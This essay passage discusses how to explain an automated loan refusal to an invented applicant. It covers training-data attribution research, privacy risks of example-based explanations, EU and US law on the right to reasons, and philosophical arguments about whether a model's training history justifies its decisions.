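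Binns and colleagues made up their similar cases, and Dodge and colleagues searched the training data for the closest matches. Neither team calculated what would have happened without those people's records, so neither showed participants a record chosen for its influence on the decision. Participants might well find an influential stranger who is nothing like them even harder to accept than a similar one, but neither experiment tested this.

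Later research has not settled the matter. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies, 23 of them in the United States, and found no validated scale for measuring how fair people think algorithmic decisions are. They describe one study in which explanations lowered perceived fairness if they helped people see that an outcome was uneven, and raised it if they helped people see that the outcome was equal.

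### Which records to show, and how many

A lender that cites past borrowers to explain a decision has to choose a few of them. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten practitioners, rather than applicants, about what they want from attribution. The practitioners built or used AI systems at work, and none had heard of training-data attribution. Developers cared a great deal about training data, but people who only used a finished system generally did not.

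The team then gave 31 developers a mock debugging tool and two mistaken predictions to investigate, one of them from a credit-scoring model. They could view between one and ten training records. In the credit task 61 per cent chose ten, and nobody in either task chose one. They wanted enough records to check their own theory of the error. They also disagreed about which change to the data was worth examining. Across both tasks, 38 per cent chose removing a record, 39 per cent giving it more weight, and 23 per cent changing its label. Mira might want to examine a changed label if she suspects a clerical error. But her aims differ from a developer's, so the developers' preference for ten records is weak evidence of what she could use.

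Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, found that filling the list from the top of the influence ranking works badly, at least by their measure. Using three small language models, they scored each set of records by how well the records' gradients could be combined to reproduce the gradient of the output being explained. A score of zero means that the set does no better than an empty one. For one common estimate of influence, the ten most influential records averaged −22.9 decibels and ten random ones −2.6. The ten records that shared the most words with the case scored 22.2.

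Surprisingly, the ten least influential records scored better than the random ones, at −0.1. A blank scores almost exactly the same, so they probably did better only because they contributed almost nothing, and the result is not a reason for lenders to use them as explanations. The measure is also only a proxy for usefulness, and no users took part in the study. Among sets that scored above zero, further training on the higher-scoring ones was more likely to reinforce the original output, but across all sets there was almost no such relationship.

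The same unusual training records rank highly for many different cases, and the top records often repeat one another. AIDE, a method by Nematov and colleagues, is designed to avoid both problems. It first keeps only records with exceptionally high influence, then picks a few that are also similar to the case and different from each other. Nematov and colleagues weight similarity at 0.8 and influence at 0.2 in this final choice.

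AIDE was tested by planting rules in a collection of text messages, for example by labelling most short messages with a question mark as spam. When a new message fitted that rule, 88 per cent of the supporting records shown by AIDE also followed it, compared with 52 per cent for plain influence functions. For two other rules the gap was only five or six percentage points.

AIDE also sorts records by what they did to the prediction and by their label. For a refusal, the four groups would be:

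| | Made the refusal more likely | Made it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrower defaulted | support | oppose by contrast |
| Past borrower repaid | support by contrast | oppose |

In Mira's table, all five defaulters support the refusal and all five repayers oppose it. The other two groups are empty, but they can have members in more complex models. For example, one handwritten 7 in Koh and Liang's study made their model less sure about another 7, so it would belong under "oppose by contrast".

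AIDE shows only the supporting groups to a user who accepts the prediction, and all four groups to a user who suspects a mistake. For a refused applicant, it matters a great deal who chooses the setting. The lender presumably believes its decision was right, and on that setting it would show Mira five defaulters and no repayers. If she is asking because she thinks the decision was wrong, she should also get the opposing records.

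### What the explanation reveals about Jonas

Jonas gave the lender his details to get a loan, and probably did not expect it to use them in a letter to a stranger. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies of the conflict between explanation and privacy. In most attacks, the attacker has to infer private information from indirect clues, such as how much each feature counted. An explanation that displays influential training records reveals those records directly.

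Someone who already knows Jonas's details could exploit this without being a refused applicant. They could submit an application identical to his and see whether his record comes back as an explanation. This often works because a record tends to influence the prediction for the person it describes. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested this on simple models trained on 2,000 hospital patients and on 2,000 people from the US census. They asked for an explanation of each training record and checked whether that record was among the five most influential.

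| People in the training data | Share of the data | Own record among the five shown |
|---|---|---|
| All hospital patients | 100% | 63% |
| Patients aged 10 or under | 0.2% | 100% |
| Asian American patients | 0.6% | 70% |
| Everyone in the census data | 100% | 21% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 40% |
| Black people | 10% | 16% |
| People under 20 | 5% | 1% |

Unusual people were often more exposed, since a model has few similar records to learn from. But some minorities, such as people under 20, were safer than average. The census model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, and hardly anyone that young does, so no single young person's record affects the model much. Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the smallest groups contained only a handful of people. As the dataset grew, the proportion of people exposed fell slowly, but the number exposed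 rose. With carefully chosen queries, the researchers could also recover nearly all the training data for models with many features.

Differential privacy and anonymisation are the most common protections in the studies that Allana and colleagues reviewed. But the more strongly differential privacy protects Jonas, the less of Mira's refusal his record can explain. Anonymisation may not help much in a small town, where his type of job, his district and the date of his loan could identify him. Allana and colleagues also describe research on counterfactual explanations in which invented examples resisted attack better than real people's records but were somewhat less plausible. An invented borrower would be no use for attribution, because only a real record can have influenced Mira's score.

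The lender could instead tell Mira that five of the ten past borrowers with her type of job defaulted. This is a better reason than Jonas's record, and it exposes him much less. But if all ten had defaulted, anyone who knew he was one of them would learn that he had defaulted. Mira also couldn't discover from a count that a clerk had recorded his loan wrongly. Someone would have to check the records themselves. This could be the auditor, or a court or regulator, as EU law provides for in some disputes over other people's data.

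## What the law requires a decision-maker to say about training

Laws in Europe and the United States limit the lender's choice of whether to tell Mira about its model's workings or its training history. Most of these laws entitle her to some account of the workings. When the law requires an account of the training, that account usually goes to someone else.

### A ten-euro phone contract

The main European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment.

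CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person seriously affected by a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision, so Mira could use the same right if she lived in the EU. In 2023 the Court had held that a credit agency's score can itself count as the automated decision if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it.

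The agency told CK little more than that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain further, and in 2019 a federal court rejected the agency's claim that the rest was a trade secret. The agency still added nothing, and Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the information the agency had sent her suggested very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

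They appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that went into her score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

For Mira, this would mean her type of job, her score of 0.50, the rule that compares her score with 0.55, and any other types of job with the same score. She could reproduce her refusal from this list and still not know that the 0.50 came from ten borrowers.

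The Vienna court went a little further in its questions to the Court of Justice, asking whether CK should also receive "information on the origin of the parameters or input variables". Mira's parameter came from ten repayment records, so a yes could have entitled her to a design-level explanation. But the Vienna court may have meant something narrower. It used "parameters" loosely for things that go into a rating, and the origin of CK's address might just be the database that supplied it.

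### What the Court decided

The Court of Justice considered the questions about content together and did not rule separately on origins. It held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to obtain the result. Part of that phrase comes from comparing translations of the GDPR, since the Czech and Polish texts have words that mean "procedure" and "principles" where the English text has "logic".

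The word "actually" helps CK. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it described to her, it has to explain the difference.

Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the kind of counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues favour.

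Mira's lender could therefore probably comply by telling her that it used only her type of job and would have approved her if her job had scored above 0.55. It would not have to mention any past borrowers. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still has to settle the dispute, so the Vienna judges had to decide what CK would receive.

### Whether "logic" includes training

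The judgment refers to a formula and a calculation rule but does not discuss model training. Anyone who wants to apply it to training history has to argue from its general wording.

Mira could argue that she can't properly contest a score of 0.50 without knowing how few people it is based on. She would have some good support, because the Court said that the right covers "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles, and that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it.

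The lender's position would have stronger legal support. In paragraph 57, the Court describes the right as one to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism" and of its result. The procedure and principles are those applied to the person's own data, and Mira's data was not used in training. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), who advised the Court before it ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, had read the right in much the same way. He thought the information should describe the method, the criteria and their weighting, and let the person check that these actually led to the result. A lender could do all of that from the finished table.

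Mira has a stronger claim to know what her score is supposed to predict. Nobody could understand the "risk" scores in the American health-care case without knowing that they estimated costs rather than illness. The label, cost, is part of the model's history, but the hospital relied on it every time it treated a high score as a sign of need. The label is therefore easier to describe as a principle applied to each patient than the make-up of the training data is. The Court did not have to decide this point.

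### Checking the answer against other people's scores

The Vienna court's expert also thought that CK should be able to check what the agency told her. According to the judgment, the expert proposed giving her a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers. Richard de la Tour describes the proposal as disclosing at least 25 comparable cases without anonymising them.

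The people on that list would be others whom the agency had scored, not necessarily people in any training data. Their scores could show that an account of the mechanism is false. Suppose Mira's lender says that it considers only type of job, but the list includes somebody with her job, assessed in the same week, who scored 0.71. The lender's account must then be incomplete or wrong. If everybody with her job scored 0.50, the account would look sound, but the list wouldn't show whether the lender had learned that score from ten borrowers or ten thousand.

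Other people's scores are also their personal data. The Court ruled that if a company believes the information it has to disclose contains trade secrets or protected data about third parties, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

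Richard de la Tour did not think companies should normally have to disclose third parties' data. He suggested that anonymised examples could help a person understand a decision. But in experiments by Binns and colleagues, volunteers who could compare different kinds of explanation thought those based on similar cases were less fair than other kinds.

The same procedure could cover Jonas's record. A judge could read it, check whether he defaulted and tell Mira only the answer. But the procedure applies to information the lender already owes her, so she would first have to establish that training records belong to the "logic involved". The judgment supports that part of her argument least.

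### What the AI Act requires, and for whom

The EU's AI Act requires much fuller records of training, but it doesn't give Mira access to them. Most of its duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, which include creditworthiness assessment, according to the law firm Cobalt. Under the Act, Mira's lender is both the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

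| Provision | What it covers | Who receives it | Date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | how the provider chooses, labels and checks its data | nobody directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | documentation of the system and its development | national authorities and certifying bodies | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | instructions for using the system and interpreting its output | deployers | 2 December 2027 |
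| Article 86 | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | the affected person | 2 August 2026 |

The duties on data address several of the failures in the health-care and welfare cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must consider what their data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is where the health-care algorithm went wrong. Their data must also be sufficiently representative, which Rotterdam's were not. Providers must look for bias too, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs, as happens at Mira's lender.

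The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the documentation must contain, including what the system "is designed to optimise for", where the training data came from, how the provider selected it, and how people labelled it. These details would explain Mira's refusal well at the design level, though the annex does not require information about the influence of particular records. But according to the Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation is meant to help authorities and certifying bodies assess the system's compliance. Under *Article 13*, a deployer that bought its model receives relevant information about the training data only "when appropriate".

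The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a person's right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention training. A lender could hardly describe the main elements of its decision to refuse Mira without mentioning her type of job, but it could easily leave out the ten borrowers.

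Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 86 should matter most when an official or loan officer makes the decision after seeing a score, because the GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an article arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect given the GDPR.

It is also unclear whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the Act's general starting date, so Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it also postponed the provision that classifies systems as high-risk. A lender could argue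 that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, and the applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

Another amended provision seems to favour the lender. It exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed duties begin, unless the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this puts a December 2026 refusal by an existing credit model outside Article 86. It is unclear whether retraining the same model on new borrowers would count as a design change. If it doesn't, a lender could keep changing the training data behind its scores without losing the exemption. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems were already in use, which would cover a welfare system like Rotterdam's if a city were still using one.

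Mira may eventually learn about the training data indirectly. Under the amended Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain a system's documentation through its supervising authority when their work requires it. If Mira complained to such a body, it could find out about the ten borrowers and act on her behalf, even if it could not show her the file.

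### American credit refusals

If Mira had applied in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would entitle her to the lender's reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. It expressly rules out answering that the lender relied on its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so "Your score was 0.50 and we require more than 0.55" would be insufficient by itself.

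"Type of job" would probably be enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of an applicant's car lowered their score, the lender must list it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. American law therefore entitles Mira to know which factors counted against her, but not why past data made them count.

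The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the main reasons from a scoring system. Suppose a larger lender awards points for job and savings:

| | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Mira's points | 20 | 15 |
| Average among applicants who only just passed | 30 | 22 |
| Average among all applicants | 26 | 24 |

Mira lost more points on her job than on her savings when compared with applicants who only just passed, but more on her savings when compared with all applicants. The lender may lawfully use either comparison, and its choice could change the main reason given in her letter. The lender may calculate the averages while developing the system, in which case the people in its development data can affect which reason she is given, but it does not have to tell her anything about them.

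An answer that described only the model's training history, such as "Our model learned from our past borrowers", would not meet the requirement, because it includes nothing about Mira that led to the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that lenders can't avoid giving specific reasons by using an algorithm too complex for them to understand. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circular.

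### A warning to judges in Wisconsin

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the workings of a risk-scoring tool to stay secret but required a warning about the tool's history. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

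Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the company kept its method secret. The state supreme court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the answers that went into the assessment, and that the scores had not determined his sentence. But it ruled that any future sentencing report containing COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

- the company has refused to reveal how it weighs the factors
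- the scores are based on group data, so they identify high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on people in Wisconsin
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

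The last two are facts about how the score was developed. They give a judge good reason to be careful, but the warning is the same for every defendant, so it could not show whether Loomis's own score was too high or whether local data would have lowered it. A 2017 commentary in the *Harvard Law Review* doubted that such warnings would make judges sceptical enough, partly because the warnings don't indicate how serious the criticisms are.

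The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling stood. Courts in other states do not have to follow it.

### Britain's "data explanation"

In 2020 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance with the Alan Turing Institute called *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The guidance comes closer than any of these rules to recommending that organisations tell individuals about training. Of its six types of explanation, the "rationale explanation" gives the reasons for a decision in plain language. The "data explanation" covers the data about the person that went into the decision, as well as the data that the developers used to train and test the model, including where they got it and how good it was.

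The guidance recommends good practice but does not create a right. British data protection law does entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. British courts may take the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment into account, but they don't have to follow it. In June 2025 Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which rewrote the rules on automated decisions, and the regulator then put its guidance under review.

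A British lender that followed the guidance might write to Mira:

> We considered only your type of job, which you gave us on your application form. We trained our model on our own past borrowers, ten of whom had your type of job. Our staff recorded whether each of them repaid.

An American lender could leave out everything after the opening sentence.

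## Whether design-level explanations answer "why me?" better than mechanism-level ones

Writers on explanation disagree about whether the extra sentences in the British letter would do Mira any good. The case for including them, and for design-level explanations in general, goes roughly like this:

1. To judge a rule, a person has to know why it is the rule.
2. A model's rule can predict well and still make no sense to people who can read it.
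3. Reading the model therefore won't always show whether its rule is a good one, so the person has to look at how people developed it.
4. A training procedure is also much shorter than the parameters it produces, so a person has a better chance of understanding it.

Most of this is sound for somebody who wants to judge the rule, but it is a weaker answer for somebody who wants to know why the lender refused her and approved the next applicant.

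### Rules that predict well and make no sense

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two complaints about models. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous and entangled that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why they should hold. Mira could read her lender's whole table, so her problem isn't that the model is inscrutable.

In their view, existing law and most technical methods deal only with inscrutability. The unstated assumption is that once people can see a rule, they can judge intuitively whether it is good. Sometimes they can. For example, researchers found that a model of pneumonia patients had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death, and anyone who knows a little about asthma could tell that something was wrong. The pattern in the hospital data was real, but it arose because asthmatics came to hospital sooner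 and got faster, more focused treatment.

Selbst and Barocas then imagine that the model had relied on skin cancer instead. A doctor could not explain that link, but would have no good reason to dismiss it either. People use machine learning largely to find patterns like this, so intuition fails where the models are most useful. People can also find an explanation intuitive too easily. In another well-known case, a model told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photos. This seems obvious once one thinks about where wolves live, but the opposite finding would have seemed just as natural. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had the snow and had to look it up.

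They propose asking directly why the model has these rules and looking for the answer in records of its development. They illustrate this with an imaginary lawsuit over a credit model that uses social media data and disadvantages Black applicants. When a lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with credit, she can only reply "the data says so". If her team had kept records, she might be able to show that adding the social media data narrowed the racial gap in their tests. Or the records might show that more intuitive features worked as well but cost too much to collect. A court might consider the narrower gap a good reason for using the data and the cost a poor one, but it couldn't discover either by examining the model.

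Plenty of people would believe that some jobs make it harder to repay a loan, so Mira's rule isn't strange. But how a rule was developed matters even when the rule is familiar. Suppose a larger lender has 10,000 past borrowers with her type of job, 5,000 of whom repaid. The entry in its table is also 0.50, and with the same cut-off it would refuse her too. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run repayment rate runs from 49 to 51 per cent for the larger lender, and from about 19 to 81 per cent for Mira's. The larger lender therefore has strong evidence that the rate is below its cut-off, while Mira's has hardly any. Explaining how the finished tables work couldn't reveal this difference, because the two entries are identical.

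I would not stretch the argument further than that.

Selbst and Barocas write about how to judge a rule, and they set aside two separate reasons for wanting an explanation, respect for the person and help in getting a better result. They also say that pointing to patterns in the training data can't sufficiently explain a decision that reflects them. They call records of development a necessary complement to an account of the model's internals, so their argument supports giving Mira both kinds of explanation.

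### A short recipe and a long dataset

The claim that training is easier to understand than the trained network comes from neuroscience as much as from computing. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of parameters. People who work with such networks understand the code well and can teach it to students. Lillicrap and Kording say nobody understands as well how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

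Lillicrap and Kording argue that only some skills can be compressed into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Engineers have struggled to shrink good image-recognition networks below about 100,000 parameters, and even those are unreadable. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

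But the code is only part of the training history. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that the vast majority of the parameters' content comes from the data and that there is no straightforward way to communicate it. Someone who had every image and label read out to them still wouldn't understand the whole. Similarly, the 203 million rows used to train Nubank's model are no easier to take in than its 330 million parameters.

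The short part of the history also applies equally to every output. "We adjusted the scores to minimise the average squared error" is as true of Mira's 0.50 as of the 0.90 that her lender gives to people in the larger type of job, where 27 of 30 borrowers repaid. The scores differ because of the records, which are the long part of the history. Nobody proposes to send Mira a list of parameters, and a mechanism-level explanation such as "We would have approved you if your job had scored above 0.55" is shorter than any training code.

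For one applicant, though, the relevant part of the data may be small. Mira needs to hear about only ten borrowers. In a large network, hundreds of records may be relevant, and then she has to rely on a summary.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, defend the study of training on other grounds in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They accept that asking why a model gave a particular output for an input is useful for compliance and for satisfying users, but think it more scientific to ask why the model developed the behaviour. An account of the training process can apply to any model the process produces. That generality helps scientists, but Mira's refusal came from one model, and a general account may leave out what was peculiar to that model.

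They also admit that no one can yet predict much from a description of training data. Suppose developers want an image generator to show women in a given profession as often as women actually work in it. Matching the share of women in the training images to that rate doesn't achieve this, and no known method does. So if a lender describes the make-up of its data to Mira, she still can't work out how its model would treat anybody, whereas a counterfactual explanation would let her do so for at least one case.

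### One history for every applicant

Tomas, another invented applicant, has the larger type of job. He applies on the same day as Mira, scores 0.90 and gets his loan. One objection is that the same training run produced both scores, so it can't explain why the lender refused her and not him. This is harder to answer than the screening-off argument, because it applies even if training affects decisions. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* holds that a relevant cause has to make a difference to the contrast in question, and Mira and Tomas differ only in their applications.

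Training-data attribution does give Mira and Tomas different answers, but only because their forms differ. Bacha and George define an attribution score for a pair consisting of one training record and one new case. Removing Jonas's record raises Mira's score and leaves Tomas's unchanged, so Jonas belongs in her explanation but not in his. In the influence formula, only the gradient of the score being explained depends on the applicant, so two people who filled in identical forms would get identical lists of influential borrowers.

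The list still helps explain Mira's score. If nine of the ten borrowers with her type of job had repaid, she would have scored 0.90 too, and having a different job from Tomas would not have lowered her score. The applications show how the two of them differ, and the training records explain why that difference mattered. The reply therefore shows that a design-level explanation can be personal, but not that it is enough without the mechanism-level one.

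Another reply is that Mira may really be asking why the lender refuses people like her, which compares how it treats a whole group with how it might have treated them. The reply succeeds completely for that question. The shared training history is no obstacle, because training on other records, or towards another target, would have changed the result for everyone in her type of job.

But a design-level explanation answers a different question, about "people like me", and there is little evidence about how many refused applicants would ask it. "People like me" is also ambiguous. Mira may think of herself as a careful tenant with ten years of rent receipts, while the model's only information about her is her job. She needs a mechanism-level explanation to find out which group the lender has put her in before she can ask why it groups people that way.

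### Whether a bad history discredits a decision

Suppose Mira learns that her score depends on ten borrowers and a careless clerk. The lender might answer that where a score came from has nothing to do with whether it is right. It would be accusing her of the genetic fallacy, a term Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined for confusing a claim's origin with its merits. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of rejecting smoking bans because the Nazis introduced one. The origin of the bans is irrelevant because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful.

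Origins matter more when people can't check a claim in any other way. The online essay *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't work through all the possible games ourselves, so if we trust its move, it's because we know how its code searches them. A loan officer who relies on a network's score is in much the same position.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out when a belief's origin counts against it. A debunking argument needs the premises that some process explains why a person holds the belief and that this process does not track the truth. Somebody who forms a belief by tossing a coin has no justification for it, even if it happens to be true. The explanation must also rule out any contribution from a process that does track the truth. Einstein, for example, might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician,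 but that is no reason to doubt relativity.

By this standard, different histories have different consequences for a lender's scores:

| How the score came about | Does it track repayment? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody with the job ever borrowed, so the score stayed at its starting value of 0.9 | no | the lender has no reason to trust it |
| Five of ten borrowers repaid, giving 0.50 | weakly | the lender has a little reason to trust it |
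| 5,000 of 10,000 borrowers repaid, giving 0.50 | well | the lender has good reason to trust it |
| 27 of 30 repaid, but a clerk swapped the labels, giving 0.10 | in reverse | a refusal is probably a mistake |

Only the swapped labels give the applicant evidence that the decision is wrong. Klement explains the difference in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) with a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Its answers are worthless as evidence, but half of them are right. We can conclude from a belief's origin that the belief is false only if the process that produced it is wrong more often than right, and such processes are rare.

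A lender could restore confidence in a badly made score by testing it on later loans, which would be like the independent evidence about smoking. Mira's lender can't do this for her type of job because it no longer lends to people with that type of job, so the ten records are all the evidence it has. A model's history therefore matters most for the people the model turns away, since the lender has the least chance to find out that the model was wrong about them.

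The lender can fairly answer a cruder version of Mira's complaint, that her score is "just" the product of an optimisation procedure. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that a purely causal account of our moral beliefs may leave out the role of good reasons, as it would for competent mathematical beliefs. Similarly, if the defaults came from winter layoffs, training made her score reflect a real fact about that line of work.

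Even a successful debunking would not get Mira her loan. As Kahane notes, showing that a belief lacks justification does not justify the opposite belief. The lender would have to look for better evidence, perhaps in her rent receipts or in other lenders' records. If the other lenders' records showed that 48 per cent of people with her job repay, it could refuse her again with good reason.

### Blaming the data

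"Our data shows that half the people in your type of job default" sounds like a fact that nobody at the lender could control. It leaves out the manager who decided that ten borrowers were enough. Naming Jonas is worse, because it suggests he is responsible for her refusal.

Mechanism-level explanations can also shift the blame. Selbst and Barocas complain that counterfactual explanations move responsibility for bad outcomes from a system's designers to the people it affects. If the lender tells Mira which jobs would have got her a loan, it implies that her job is what needs to change.

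A lender can avoid this at either level by saying what it chose and which alternatives it rejected. Some of those alternatives have nothing to do with training. Selbst and Barocas imagine a credit union that sends everyone with a predicted risk of default between 40 and 60 per cent to a loan officer for review. A loan officer there would have reviewed Mira's case, because her predicted risk was 50 per cent. Her lender chose to let the cut-off decide, and neither the table nor the training records would show that it had another option.

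### Whether a belief and a goal are enough

The philosopher John Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, thinks that people often need much less than this to assess a decision. When a council bans tall buildings, we want to know what the councillors believed and were trying to achieve, not what was happening in their brains. Zerilli argues that we should generally accept the same kind of explanation when a machine takes over a human decision-maker's job. He does not claim that machines literally have beliefs, but he thinks that describing them as if they did can be both brief and accurate enough to predict what they will do, and that this is often sufficient.

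One of his examples is a system that assesses prisoners for parole. Suppose it treats people as high-risk if their offence scores above 8 for seriousness and they are over 21. We can then predict that it will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a category 7 offence as low-risk. If it instead counted a prisoner's Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, knowing that would be enough to challenge the decision in court, whatever the training data contained.

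Zerilli is right about cases like that. If Mira objects that no lender should consider type of job, she can do so without knowing anything about past borrowers. But the lender with ten borrowers and the lender with 10,000 would have the same apparent belief, that half the people in her job repay, and the same apparent goal. Zerilli expects the person assessing a decision to bring knowledge of the field, such as what prudent lending requires. A prudent lender would ask how many borrowers the belief was based on, so Mira would still need that number. Likewise, if a human loan officer told her that people in her line of work often default, she could reasonably ask how many of them he had dealt with.

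He allows for exceptions. When a system relies on a puzzling correlation, as with asthma and pneumonia, people may need to know what explains it, and sometimes nobody knows. He calls these deeper explanations "design-level", but Daniel Dennett, from whom he takes the term, used it for how a system's parts function. An account of training history is only one possible explanation of such a correlation.

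### What each level gives Mira

If different explanations suit different purposes, perhaps neither level of explanation is better overall. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* divides explanations into four types: those that expose a model's inner mechanisms, those that make an output understandable, those that support general expectations about the model, and those that justify using it in its social setting. None can replace the others. Attribution methods also serve several purposes. Matlin and colleagues want developers to use them to choose training data, but say their distinctive value is explanation.

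Here is what each level offers for Mira's five possible reasons for asking:

| What Mira wants | Mechanism-level explanation | Design-level explanation |
|---|---|---|
| To understand the refusal | her job scores 0.50, below the cut-off | five of ten past borrowers with her job defaulted |
| To correct an error | whether the lender entered her job wrongly | whether a clerk mislabelled a past borrower |
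| To change the outcome | which jobs score above 0.55 | whether her job's score is likely to change |
| To contest the rule | type of job is all that counts | the lender had only ten records, and chose to predict repayment |
| To judge whether the lender wronged her | it ignored her rent receipts | what the lender knew about its data, and what else it could have done |

To understand the decision, she needs the mechanism-level answer first, because she can't make sense of the ten borrowers until she knows that her job decided the case. Whether she then wants to hear about them depends on how curious she is.

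If the mistake is on Mira's own form, the lender can correct the entry and run the same model again. A mistake in the training data is harder to fix. If the lender only changes Jonas's label from "defaulted" to "repaid" in its files, the table still contains 0.50 and Mira gets the same refusal. Deleting his record wouldn't help her either. By the screening-off argument, the records affect her only through the parameters once training is over, so the lender has to change the parameters.

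Retraining with the corrected label would raise her score to 0.60. The lender could also estimate the change with an influence function, by removing the pull of the old label and adding that of the new one:

$$\frac1{10}\times\frac12\times(1+1)=0.10.$$

This gives exactly 0.60, because the number of records stays the same. Such repairs are less dependable in large networks. Biderman and colleagues note that trying to make a language model unlearn something often makes it worse in general, partly because memorised text depends on components the model also uses for ordinary language.

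The lender could overrule the model and approve Mira by hand. That would be enough for her, but the next applicant with her job would still score 0.50. Biderman and colleagues criticise repairs of this kind. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but didn't change the bias in the model. Retraining alone wouldn't reverse Mira's refusal, which stands until somebody scores her again.

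If a rejected loan applicant wants a different outcome next time, the mechanism-level explanation is clearly better, because she can't change what past borrowers in the training data did with their loans. But the training history can still be useful to her. If she knows the lender is collecting no new records about people with her job, she can see that waiting a year and reapplying is probably pointless.

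A refused applicant who wants to contest the rule is usually better served by the design-level explanation, unless she objects to the lender using type of job at all. Loi and colleagues go further and warn that counterfactual explanations risk misleading the public about whether a model is justifiable. If she hears only that another job would have got her the loan, she may assume that the lender had good evidence about both jobs.

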